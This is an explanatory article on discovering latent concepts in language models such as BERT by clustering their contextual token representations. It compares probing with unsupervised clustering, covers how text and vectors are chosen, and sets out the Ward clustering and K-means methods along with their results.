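# Finding latent concepts in language models by clustering their token representations

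## What it means to find concepts by clustering

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and these vectors contain much of what the model has learned about language. The individual numbers mean little to a person, so interpretability researchers look for ways to work out what information the vectors contain. In one approach, which took its present form around 2022, they collect the vectors of hundreds of thousands of words in running text and use a clustering algorithm to group vectors that are close together. They then look at what the words in each group have in common. One group may contain superlative adjectives and another sums of money, and each group is a candidate for a concept that the model has learned.

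### Tokens, layers and contextual representations

Most of the founding studies examined BERT, a model Google released in 2018 and trained largely to fill in hidden words. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several pieces, called subwords. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how BERT starts with a stored vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. Within each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector.

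The stored vector is static, meaning it is the same wherever the token occurs. After the first layer, the vector for each occurrence of a word depends on the surrounding text. The vector that a model computes for one occurrence at a given layer is called a contextual representation.

The word "trump" shows why it matters whether the clustered vectors are static or contextual. It can be a verb, a surname or part of the name of a building. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) sorted the 50,265 static vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, into 200 clusters, and "Trump" was grouped with "Obama", "Putin", "Tillerson" and "Clinton". That grouping suits the politician, but a sentence about an apartment in Trump Tower starts from the same vector. Contextual representations can differ between occurrences of the same word. When *Latent Concept-based Explanation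 of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) clustered them, some occurrences of "trump" were grouped with verbs, others with family names and others with the names of towers.

### Why neighbouring vectors share properties

Clustering word vectors is useful only if the distance between them reflects some property of the words. There was reason to expect this before transformers. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes a method that gives each word one static vector and trains it to predict nearby words. The vectors of two words that appear in the same contexts must predict the same neighbors, so training pushes them together. Words can also be alike in more than one way. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) notes that nouns with similar endings lie close together in a subspace, meaning along only some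 directions of the space. The pattern was soon familiar enough that *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) mentions only in passing that the names of countries, composers and universities tend to form clusters.

Coenen and colleagues looked for the same regularity in BERT. Their tool took a word, found 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it, and plotted the word's contextual representations in two dimensions. The occurrences of "die" fell into three well-separated clusters, one per meaning, and within one cluster the points were roughly ordered by how many people had died. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make clusters look more distinct than they are, so the team's numerical test is stronger evidence. They averaged the vectors for each sense of a word in a labelled corpus, then gave every new occurrence the sense with the nearest average.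 This scored 71.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Always guessing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8, and the earlier model ELMo scored 70.1. A vector's position therefore does reflect the word's sense, though using it improved on the most-frequent-sense guess by only about six points.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives two reasons to be cautious about clusters. The first is that occurrences of the same word grow less alike in the upper layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Words with few senses, such as "the", "of" and "to", were among those that varied most, which suggests that the models don't simply pick one of a few stored senses for each word. On average, a single fixed direction accounted for less than 5% of the variance in a word's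 representations. A cluster may well be part of a continuous spread, with no gap around it. The second reason is that contextual representations crowd into a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, two words picked at random have almost perfect cosine similarity, so a high score there doesn't show that words are related.

In *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, Berger (2020) made an early attempt to explore the whole space by clustering. He sorted BERT's vectors into 50 clusters and built an interface for browsing them. Three graduate students who tried it found groupings around parts of speech, dates, religion and the parts of buildings. With only three users, this evidence is anecdotal. The text was a book on Scottish cathedrals and abbeys, which explains the religion and building groupings and suggests how much the concepts found depend on the choice of text.

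### What probes can and cannot show

Berger called his clusters "unsupervised probes", in contrast to the supervised probes that were standard at the time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a second, usually much smaller model. The researcher runs the language model over text with known labels, such as parts of speech, saves the vectors from one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. If the classifier does well on new text, the vectors contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019 and credits it with a rich catalogue of what model activations contain.

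One of two complaints that pushed some researchers towards clustering is that a probe finds only the property the researcher names. Belinkov points out that this limits probing to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties that somebody already thought relevant. A probe for numerals can show that BERT's vectors mark numerals, but it won't reveal that BERT also distinguishes percentages from sums of money unless someone thinks to test for that.

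The other complaint is that a strong probe may learn the property from its labelled examples rather than find it in the representation. A contextual representation usually retains which word it came from, and a powerful classifier with plenty of labelled examples can memorise a table from words to labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation. They randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word in a corpus and used that tag wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. On ELMo's vectors, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random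 tags.

These figures are a stronger objection to powerful probes than to probing itself. The linear probe was only a tenth of a point less accurate and memorised far less, and control tasks have since become a routine safeguard. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies the vectors that models compute while writing out their reasoning, trains control probes alongside the real ones. All 50 main probes did better than controls with shuffled labels. Probing also requires researchers to name the property in advance. That limitation is harder to get around, and it is the better argument for clustering.

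### From weak supervision to none

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, found a halfway house. They gave a probe only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, and arranged for it to invent its own subtypes along the way. An ordinary yes-or-no classifier computes one score from a vector x. Theirs computes 32, one for each latent class, and merges them:

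P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · x))

Here wᵢ holds the learned weights for class i, and σ converts a score into a probability. One high score among the 32 is enough for a "yes", so each class can specialise in a different sort of entity. The highest-scoring class becomes the phrase's category. Without further training terms, the classifier tended to put nearly everything into two or three classes, so the team added one term that rewards using many classes overall and another that rewards assigning each phrase confidently to one class. With both terms, the effective number of classes for BERT's named entities rose from 2.9 to 7.0, compared with 9.7 in the human annotation.

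The training labels did not distinguish persons from dates, but the classes induced from ELMo matched the category of persons with an F1 of 0.81, against 0.48 for BERT. BERT did better on dates, with 0.70 against 0.38. With both models, the induced classes grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with ordinals and kept larger numbers apart, whereas the annotation scheme separates "three" from "third". F1 was 0.03 or below for languages, laws and events.

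Because the probe's categories are not specified in advance, a match with a familiar category is stronger evidence that the model represents it than a supervised probe's accuracy would be. A missing category proves little, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, because the method can miss structure that is there. They kept some supervision because clustering raw vectors gives the researcher little control, and in earlier studies it tended to pick out the most dominant features, such as word identity and word sense.

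Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, accepted that risk and dropped the supervision. They argued that any guiding task affects which concepts appear, so the result may not reflect what the raw vectors encode, and that a trained classifier brings back the worry about memorising. They applied Ward clustering, which builds groups from the bottom up by merging the most compatible ones, directly to BERT's contextual representations, and only then looked at what the clusters contained. Both approaches are biased, guided search towards the subject of its task and unguided search towards whatever varies most in the vectors. The second bias is probably easier to accept for a researcher who wants to find out which concepts are there without guessing them first.

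### Three claims in the word "concept"

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely as "a group of words that are meaningful", by which they mean words linked by some linguistic relation. The relation can be of almost any kind. Names of ice hockey teams share a meaning, first-person singular verbs share a grammatical form, words beginning with "anti" share a string of letters, and words that open a sentence share a position. They call a cluster a "concept candidate" until human annotators recognise the relation, and a latent concept after that. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team, drops the annotation requirement and counts any cluster of contextual representations as an "encoded concept". The two definitions are not interchangeable, and "the model has learned this concept" can mean at least three things.

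Finding a concept by clustering can mean that the vectors form a group. This is a claim about geometry, and it is easy to make on too little evidence, because the usual clustering algorithms return as many clusters as the researcher requests, whatever the shape of the data. Information can also be present in the vectors without forming a cluster. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, ran 36,308 Reddit comments, labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, through seven current models and clustered one vector per comment. In every model, the best-separated solution had two clusters, which roughly divided positive from negative feeling. Linear probes on the same vectors still recovered a good deal of the 28-way labelling, with F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.40. This clearly illustrates the earlier description by Sajjad and colleagues of probing and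 clustering as complementary, since probes detect information that is present, while clustering picks out the distinctions that dominate the layout of the space.

Finding a concept can mean finding a cluster that people can interpret. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters they examined meaningful. These judgments depend partly on what the annotators know, since someone who does not follow football will not recognize a cluster of German players. A cluster that no one can interpret may still reflect a regularity in the text, and Dalvi and colleagues leave open the possibility that BERT has learned relations that people cannot recognize.

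Finding a concept can also mean finding a group that the model uses to produce its output. Clusters can be tight and easy to interpret without the model using them, and a successful probe doesn't establish use either. Belinkov's review cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors. They found that removing a property that is easy to detect with a probe doesn't always do much harm to the model's predictions. Yu and colleagues hypothesized that the cluster nearest to a word's vector is the facet of the word the model is using. They tested this by altering representations, which changed the model's prediction in up to 46% of cases. Removal tests of this kind are the only step in the procedure that directly tests whether the model uses a group, and many clustering studies omit it.

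### The steps of the procedure

The outline has stayed much the same since 2022, while newer work swaps out individual parts. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to program code and has GPT-4o write labels for the clusters. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces the clustering algorithm with a codebook, a fixed set of learned vectors to the nearest of which each representation goes. A full study runs as follows:

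1. Choose a body of text and limit how many occurrences of each word to keep.
2. Run the text through the model and save the contextual representation of every kept word at each layer.
3. Cluster the vectors, one layer at a time.
4. Compare the clusters with human-defined categories, such as plural noun or animal.
5. Read and name the clusters that match no category.
6. Alter or remove a cluster's information and measure whether the model's output changes.

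## Choosing the text and extracting the vectors

Dalvi and colleagues wanted a large collection of text from many domains, but they used a corpus of 2018 news. It has 359 million tokens, counting whole words and punctuation marks before BERT splits any of them. They drew 250,000 sentences at random, which gave them about 5 million tokens. Ward clustering needs around 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the sample. They discarded closed-class words, words that occur only once, and words that occur more than ten times.

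Closed-class words are the small, fixed sets of grammatical words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. The paper's only stated reason for dropping them is to save memory, but a few dozen of these words also account for a large part of any English text and would use up most of the available places. Without them, the clusters can't show how BERT treats, say, prepositions of place. Dropping words that occur only once loses less information, because a single occurrence can't show how a word's vector changes with its context, and many such words in a news corpus are probably misspellings or names.

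### From sentences to vectors

Dalvi and colleagues split each sentence into words with the Moses tokenizer, a standard tool from machine translation, and ran the whole sentence through BERT. They used the filters only to choose which vectors to keep, so a discarded "the" or "of" still influences the vectors of its neighbors. For each remaining word they saved 13 vectors of 768 numbers, one from each of BERT's 12 layers and one from the embedding layer before them. The embedding layer is a useful baseline because its vectors don't yet depend on the surrounding words.

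BERT's own tokenizer then creates a difficulty, because it produces several vectors for a word that it splits. It breaks "Mauritians" into four pieces, "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s". Dalvi and colleagues took the mean of the pieces' vectors. For a word with m pieces, whose vectors at some layer are v₁ to vₘ, the word's contextual representation at that layer is

v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces gives each word one vector per layer, so researchers can compare clusters with dictionaries and grammatical categories, which apply to whole words. They can also compare models that split words differently. GPT-2, for example, breaks "Mauritians" into "M", "aur", "it" and "ians", and the vectors for these pieces can't be matched directly with those from a model that splits the word another way. However, the mean gives a meaningless fragment as much weight as an informative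 one. Words can also end up close together only because they share fragments, particularly in the lower layers, where context has had less effect.

Most later studies use NeuroX, an open-source Python toolkit, for this work. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes how it runs a model over a text, saves the output of each layer, and combines the vectors of each word's pieces into one. The user can choose the average, the first piece or the last piece. In models such as GPT-2, which read from left to right, the last piece may be the better choice, because only its vector can contain information about the whole word. Matching pieces to words is tricky enough to justify a shared tool. The French model FlauBERT, for example, splits "qu'" in one context and leaves it whole in another. NeuroX can also save each number in 16 bits instead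 of 32 or 64. Saving all 13 vectors for all 5 million tokens of the news sample would take about 200 GB at 32 bits and about 100 GB at 16.

### Rare words or common words

The limit of ten occurrences strongly affects which concepts can appear, because a word that occurs ten times or fewer in a sample of 5 million tokens is rare. Common news words like "government", "win" and "police" occur far more often, so the rule removes them in all their senses. Surnames, names of small towns, technical terms and odd spellings remain.

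Sajjad and colleagues drew a sample of the same size from the same news corpus but selected words in almost the opposite way. They dropped every word that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, which left 25,000 distinct words with ten contexts each. Taken literally, the two selection rules overlap only for words that occur exactly ten times.

Capping each word at ten contexts brings back the ordinary vocabulary and stops the most frequent words from crowding out the rest, but it also makes rare senses easy to miss. If the ten contexts are a random sample, a sense that accounts for 5% of a word's uses has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of appearing in none of them. For a sense that accounts for 1% of uses, the chance is about 90%. A single occurrence may be enough for a rare sense to join a cluster of other words, as "trump" used as a verb might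 join other verbs. But a concept made up mainly of rare senses would have too few members to form its own cluster.

To test how much the choice of word frequency matters, Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis on words that occur between 2 and 10 times, the range that Dalvi and colleagues describe. The main patterns across layers were much the same, but the results shifted somewhat for WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and for LIWC, a set of word lists for psychological categories. The team attributed the shift to the large number of proper nouns among the rarer words.

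In the founding work, Dalvi and colleagues' annotators used 174 labels for the clusters they examined in BERT's last layer, and 29 of these give a geographic origin, such as Polynesia, Myanmar or Switzerland. BERT evidently does separate names by origin, but the surplus of rare names in the sample gives it many chances to do so. The number of such clusters is therefore weak evidence of how prominent the distinction is when BERT processes ordinary text.

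It is not entirely clear what the original rule was. Yu and colleagues dropped words that occur fewer than five times, kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, and called these settings consistent with Dalvi and colleagues' work. That would make sense if the 2022 rule had capped the occurrences of common words instead of excluding those words. The numbers favor the literal reading, that common words were excluded. With 25,000 words occurring at least ten times in a sample of this size, a cap of ten would have left about 250,000 tokens from those words alone, well over the 210,000 reported. But one of the annotators' labels is for months of the year, and month names are common in the news, which suggests that common words were kept.

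Yu and colleagues justify their limit of 20 by assuming that a word has at most 20 facets, meaning distinct uses or aspects. Twenty random contexts may not include all of them, because most will show the word's most common uses. A sense that accounts for 5% of uses has a 36% chance of not appearing in the sample. The limit has nevertheless become something of a convention, and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses it for its clustering baseline.

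### How much text is enough

Yu and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, the clusters tend to be sparse and too incoherent to suggest a clear concept. The 1,000 figure is best treated as a rough minimum, and their experiments used between 9,000 and about 36,600 training examples.

More text helps well beyond that point. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, used K-means, a clustering algorithm that needs less computation, to group vectors from versions of BERT that had been further trained to label words. They made 600 clusters in each run and counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 95% of its words were that part of speech. With 245,000 vectors from the last layer, 60.2% of the clusters matched a part of speech, and together they covered 60.0% of the parts of speech. With 906,000 vectors,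 these figures rose to 68.3% and 75.5%. Results for semantic categories improved similarly. For a much finer set of grammatical categories, coverage rose only from 23.6% to 25.9%.

Part of the gain in coverage probably comes from rare categories. Hawasly and colleagues counted only clusters with more than five distinct words, and a small sample may not contain enough different words from a rare category to form such a cluster. Which words a filter removes can matter as much as how many it removes. On Llama-2, a larger and newer model, removing very rare and very common words lowered both scores. Some categories, such as determiners, consist almost entirely of common words, so filtering by frequency can eliminate them.

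These results weaken the case for strict filters, which researchers introduced mainly to save memory. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports runs with 500,000 vectors for both K-means and its own codebook method. But the scores measure only agreement with categories linguists already have, so they don't show whether more text also improves the unfamiliar clusters, which are the main reason for clustering.

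### Whether to reduce the dimensions first

Statisticians often reduce the number of dimensions before clustering data that has hundreds of them. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps only the first few dozen. Sajjad and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because it might lose information and they wanted to keep the model's original space.

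Their caution about PCA seems right for a study looking for unknown concepts. PCA keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, but a fine distinction, such as the one BERT makes between percentages and sums of money, could depend on directions that vary little. PCA would also have done little for the memory problem, because most of the 400 GB is used for comparisons between pairs of vectors, and shortening the vectors doesn't change the number of pairs.

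However, distances in the full space combine every kind of similarity at once, and a few strong directions can outweigh the rest. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that taking principal components into account might allow a more controlled analysis, but they leave this to future work. A researcher could keep only the strongest components, or remove them to see which groupings appear without them. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* instead trains a small network to transform the vectors before grouping them. The transformed vectors have as many dimensions as the originals, and a direct linear path through the network helps to keep them close to the model's own space, but the resulting groups still describe a learned version of that space.

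### General text or task text

News suits a study of what a model has learned about language in general because it covers many subjects, and researchers can compare several models on the same sentences. The task's own data are the better choice for studying how a model performs a particular task. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) examines models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, and clusters vectors from the task's training data. Yu and colleagues do the same because they want to explain individual predictions. They match the words of a new sentence to clusters from the training text, which works only if that text uses those words in similar ways.

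Researchers using task data must also decide whether to include the [CLS] token. BERT adds this special token to the start of every input, and a classifier built on BERT bases its prediction on the token's final vector. A study of vocabulary has little reason to include [CLS], since it has no part of speech or dictionary meaning, but the token is important for explaining a classifier's decisions. When Yu and colleagues measured how much each token contributed to predictions about film reviews, [CLS] contributed the most in the last layer.

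They therefore treated [CLS] as another word but exempted it from the limit of 20 occurrences, so their 13,878 training examples for film reviews contribute 13,878 [CLS] vectors. Some of the resulting clusters contain only words, some only [CLS] tokens, and some a mixture. A cluster of [CLS] tokens represents a group of whole sentences, which is harder to interpret than a list of words, so the team showed readers five sentences picked at random from it. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* also uses the [CLS] vector for models like BERT, and uses the vector of the final token for models that generate text. It takes vectors from the last layer only, on the grounds that these are the most closely tied to the task. This saves a lot of computation but can't show how concepts develop from layer to layer.

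The clusters describe how a model arranges the words of whichever text researchers choose. Sixteen of the 174 labels from the news sample concern sport, and one is for characters from *Game of Thrones*, which fits a corpus from 2018. Yu and colleagues found a cluster about managing users and running an online community in a model trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. If a concept is missing, the model may not have learned it or the text may have lacked the words for it, and the clusters alone aren't enough to tell which. The check by Sajjad and colleagues offers only limited reassurance, because their second sample had a different vocabulary but came from the same year's news.

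## Grouping the vectors into clusters

After saving a layer's vectors, researchers sort them into groups with an algorithm that needs no labels. Most studies of latent concepts use either Ward clustering or K-means. Both algorithms search for clusters whose vectors lie close to their average, or centroid. They search in different ways, and K-means can handle much more text.

### Ward clustering

Ward clustering starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until K clusters remain, where K is a number the researcher chooses. At each step it makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids. For a cluster A with centroid μ(A), this squared distance is

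Δ(A) = sum of ‖x − μ(A)‖² over all vectors x in A

A cluster of one vector has a Δ of zero. Merging clusters A and B raises the total by Δ(A ∪ B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B), because two groups of vectors now have to share one centroid. Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, give a simpler formula for this merge cost:

D(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of vectors in the two clusters. The fraction at the front is ½ for two single vectors and 50 for two clusters of 100 vectors each, so at the same distance between centroids, the formula gives a value 100 times as large for the two large clusters. For a single vector and a cluster of 100, the fraction is just under 1. Ward clustering therefore tends to merge single vectors and small clusters into other clusters before it merges large clusters with each other.

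The numbers 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15, treated as vectors with one dimension, are enough to show the procedure:

1. Each number starts alone. Merging 1 with 2 costs ½ × 1² = 0.5, and merging 6 with 7 costs the same. The next cheapest merge, 2 with 6, would cost 8.
2. The algorithm makes the two cheap merges one after the other. This leaves {1, 2} with centroid 1.5, {6, 7} with centroid 6.5, and {15}.
3. Merging {1, 2} with {6, 7} now costs (2 × 2 / 4) × 5² = 25. Merging {6, 7} with {15} would cost (2 × 1 / 3) × 8.5², or about 48, and merging {1, 2} with {15} would cost 121.5.
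4. The algorithm makes the merge that costs 25 and ends with two clusters, {1, 2, 6, 7} and {15}.

The two merges at 0.5 are tied, and *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) notes that software needs a rule for breaking ties. The order makes no difference here, but it can change later merges in other data. In *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, Murtagh and Legendre (2011) traced the method to a 1963 publication and found that common software packages express its merging criterion differently. Two studies that both report using Ward clustering may therefore get slightly different clusters from the same vectors.

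The merge costs in the example never fall from one step to the next, and Großwendt and colleagues proved that this always holds. A large jump, such as the one from 0.5 to 25, is a sign that the algorithm has started joining groups that are far apart. The algorithm chooses the best merge for the next step only and never undoes it, so two vectors that join early stay together even if separating them would make a later clustering better.

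How much harm this does depends on the data. Großwendt and colleagues showed that Ward clustering gets within a factor of two of the lowest possible total if the clusters are well separated, meaning that their centroids are at least about 4.8 times the widest cluster's radius apart. If the clusters are also the same size, it finds the best clustering. They also constructed examples without such separation, in which the result gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows. Those examples are artificial, but the guarantee probably doesn't apply to language models either, because contextual representations often have no clear gaps between groups.

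### Why Ward clustering runs out of memory

To choose which two clusters to merge, Ward clustering compares every pair of clusters, and at the start each vector is its own cluster. A set of n vectors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 200,000 vectors make about 20 billion pairs. Storing one eight-byte number per pair takes about 160 GB, while the vectors themselves, with 768 four-byte numbers each, take about 0.6 GB. Sajjad and colleagues report 400 GB for this many vectors, which suggests that the software also needs a good deal of working space. Doubling the number of vectors roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so 400,000 vectors would need about 1,600 GB.

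Newer hardware hasn't removed the limit. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports that Ward clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. It needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets. That is less than the 400 GB reported for BERT, even though each Qwen vector has 2,048 numbers and each BERT vector has 768. The software differs, but this is consistent with memory depending mainly on the number of pairs.

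Dalvi and colleagues considered two other merging rules. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of members from the two clusters. They decided against both because each depends on its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data. For example, single linkage can join two distinct groups through a thin chain of vectors between them, which is a serious risk when meanings differ only gradually.

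### How many clusters to make

A single run of Ward clustering provides a clustering for every possible K, because the researcher can stop after any merge. This makes different values easy to compare but doesn't identify the right one. Sajjad and colleagues tried the two standard methods for choosing K, but got opposite results, neither of which was usable.

The elbow method is to plot the total squared distance against K and look for a bend, after which extra clusters bring little improvement. The total can only fall as K rises, and it reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster. Sajjad and colleagues found no bend, so the method led them towards values of K at which many clusters contained fewer than five words. The silhouette score compares each vector's distance from the other members of its cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, so it is highest when clusters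 are clearly separated. It was highest at K = 10. With about 250,000 vectors, that would put 25,000 in the average cluster, too many to separate percentages from sums of money.

Both results make sense if the vectors form a few broad regions with no clear gaps inside them. Iyer and colleagues' study of emotion similarly found the best separation at only two clusters. If the vectors are arranged this way, the space has no natural number of fine-grained concepts, and researchers have to choose K based on how much detail they want.

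Sajjad and colleagues then tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and settled on 1,000, though they acknowledged that it might not be the best value. Dalvi and colleagues also used 1,000, because they wanted few clusters with more than 1,000 tokens and few with under five distinct words. When Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with 600 clusters, the main trends across layers stayed the same. Individual concepts are more sensitive to the number of clusters. For example, the clusters for percentages and for sums of money are neighbors in Dalvi and colleagues' merge tree, and a small enough K would combine them into a single cluster of decimal numbers.

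Later studies have generally used fewer clusters. Hawasly and colleagues used 600, and the Ward baseline in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* used 400. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) sorted 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters, then combined these into 12 larger groups. Its average cluster has about 61,000 tokens, so the clusters can only represent broad kinds of text or function.

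A large K also produces tiny clusters, which make the results look better than they are. Studies usually count a cluster as aligned with a human-defined category if at least 90% or 95% of its words belong to that category. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great". It aligns perfectly with the category of adjectives, but two words are little evidence that the model groups adjectives together.

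Chance alone produces many such matches. If 30% of the words in a sample are singular nouns and an algorithm groups words at random, about 9% of its two-word clusters will consist entirely of singular nouns (0.3²), compared with about 0.2% of its five-word clusters (0.3⁵). If every word has its own cluster, every cluster will match a category. Alignment scores from studies with different values of K are therefore not directly comparable.

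One remedy is to set a minimum size. Hawasly and colleagues, for example, require more than five distinct words per cluster. Another is to use a measure that corrects for chance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares K-means clusters with human categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The clusters scored significantly above chance for every model tested. But such measures compare two complete groupings of the same words, so they are harder to apply when most clusters match no category.

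### K-means and the Leaders algorithm

K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. It picks K starting centroids and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then alternates between moving each centroid to the average of its assigned vectors and reassigning the vectors, until the centroids stop moving or it reaches a set number of rounds. A round never raises the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids, which Ward clustering also tries to keep small.

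Unlike Ward clustering, K-means can move a vector to a different cluster at any point, but it can still settle on a poor solution. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15, and K = 2. Starting with centroids at 7 and 15 produces {1, 2, 6, 7} and {15}, with a total squared distance to the centroids of 26. Starting with centroids at 1 and 6 produces {1, 2} and {6, 7, 15}, with a total of about 49, and the algorithm stops there because every number is already closest to its own centroid. Finding the best solution for certain is computationally intractable in general, even for two clusters, as Großwendt and colleagues note. Researchers therefore run K-means from several random starting points (Hawasly and colleagues used ten) and keep the run with the lowest total.

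K-means saves memory because it compares each vector only with the cluster centroids. For 906,000 vectors and 600 clusters, each round takes about 544 million comparisons. Ward clustering would have to consider about 410 billion pairs of vectors, and storing one distance per pair would take more than 3,000 GB.

The Leaders algorithm makes Ward clustering practical on larger datasets by first reducing the number of vectors. It goes through the vectors once, in any order. If a vector lies within a chosen distance τ of an earlier one, it becomes a follower of that vector, the leader. The algorithm then replaces each leader and its followers with their centroid, and Ward clustering runs on the centroids alone. The result depends on τ and the order of the vectors, and it can differ from Ward clustering on the full data. Hawasly and colleagues had to search for a value of τ that left few enough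 centroids to fit in memory.

### Comparing the algorithms

Hawasly and colleagues tested all three methods on BERT. No one knows the correct clustering of a model's vectors, so they used word labels as a substitute. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to label words with parts of speech, semantic tags such as "person" or "past tense", or CCG tags, a set of over 1,000 tags that describe how a word combines grammatically with its neighbors. Fine-tuning rearranges the vectors in the upper layers around the labels, so a good clustering method should recover those labels.

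They first gave every method the same sample of 222,000 to 245,000 vectors, about as many as Ward clustering could process. Then they let each method use as much data as would fit in 500 GB of memory, which for K-means and Leaders meant the full sets of 797,000 to 923,000 vectors. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of clusters that align with a category at a 95% threshold, and the second is coverage, the percentage of categories that at least one cluster aligns with.

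| Method and data | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | CCG tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, sample | 47.8 / 60.0 | 46.8 / 50.7 | 67.2 / 22.6 |
| K-means, same sample | 60.2 / 60.0 | 58.8 / 59.7 | 70.5 / 23.6 |
| Leaders, full data | 62.0 / 71.1 | 58.2 / 61.2 | 73.5 / 25.5 |
| K-means, full data | 68.3 / 75.5 | 68.0 / 67.2 | 76.8 / 25.9 |

On the same sample, K-means aligned more clusters than Ward clustering in all three schemes, by 12 points for parts of speech and semantic tags and by 3 for CCG tags. Leaders gave the same results as Ward clustering on the sample, because the sample already fits in memory and doesn't need shrinking. Leaders on the full data did much better than Ward clustering on the sample, which suggests that much of the benefit of extra text doesn't depend on K-means.

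K-means did better on equal data, which is somewhat surprising because both methods are designed to minimize the same total. A likely reason is that K-means can correct early assignments. Its advantage is unlikely to come from tiny clusters, because Ward clustering produced more small clusters, along with a longer tail of very large ones. The median cluster had 275 words with Ward clustering and 319 with K-means.

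K-means also used much less memory and less processor time. For parts of speech, it clustered 906,000 vectors using 13.6 GB of memory and about 9 hours of processor time. Ward clustering used 450 GB and nearly 14 hours for 245,000 vectors. Leaders used 421 GB and about 14 hours for the full data, not counting the search for τ.

For CCG tags, Leaders aligned more clusters than K-means in layers 10 and 11, with 79.0% against 75.2% in layer 10. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that CCG tags, which are built from smaller parts, may suit a method that builds clusters in the same way. On XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, the two methods had identical coverage and aligned nearly the same share of clusters with parts of speech (56.5% for Leaders and 56.3% for K-means). On RoBERTa, K-means had much higher coverage, with 77.8% against 64.4%.

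These results are good evidence that K-means can recover categories a model has been trained to separate. They are weaker evidence that it can find unknown concepts in a model without such training, which is what most researchers want to use it for. Fine-tuning probably pulls words with the same tag into compact groups, which K-means finds most easily.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports less favorable results for K-means. It used three language models to judge how well each method's concepts fitted a classifier's predictions. Concepts from Ward clustering had a better average rank than those from K-means in seven of the nine settings that used RoBERTa, Llama-2 or Qwen, though some of the differences were very small. Removing a concept from a vector changed the predictions of RoBERTa and Qwen by similar amounts with both methods, but changed Llama-2's predictions more with Ward clustering.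 The comparison isn't entirely even, because the Ward version used a trained classifier to match new words to concepts, while the K-means version chose the centroid with the highest cosine similarity.

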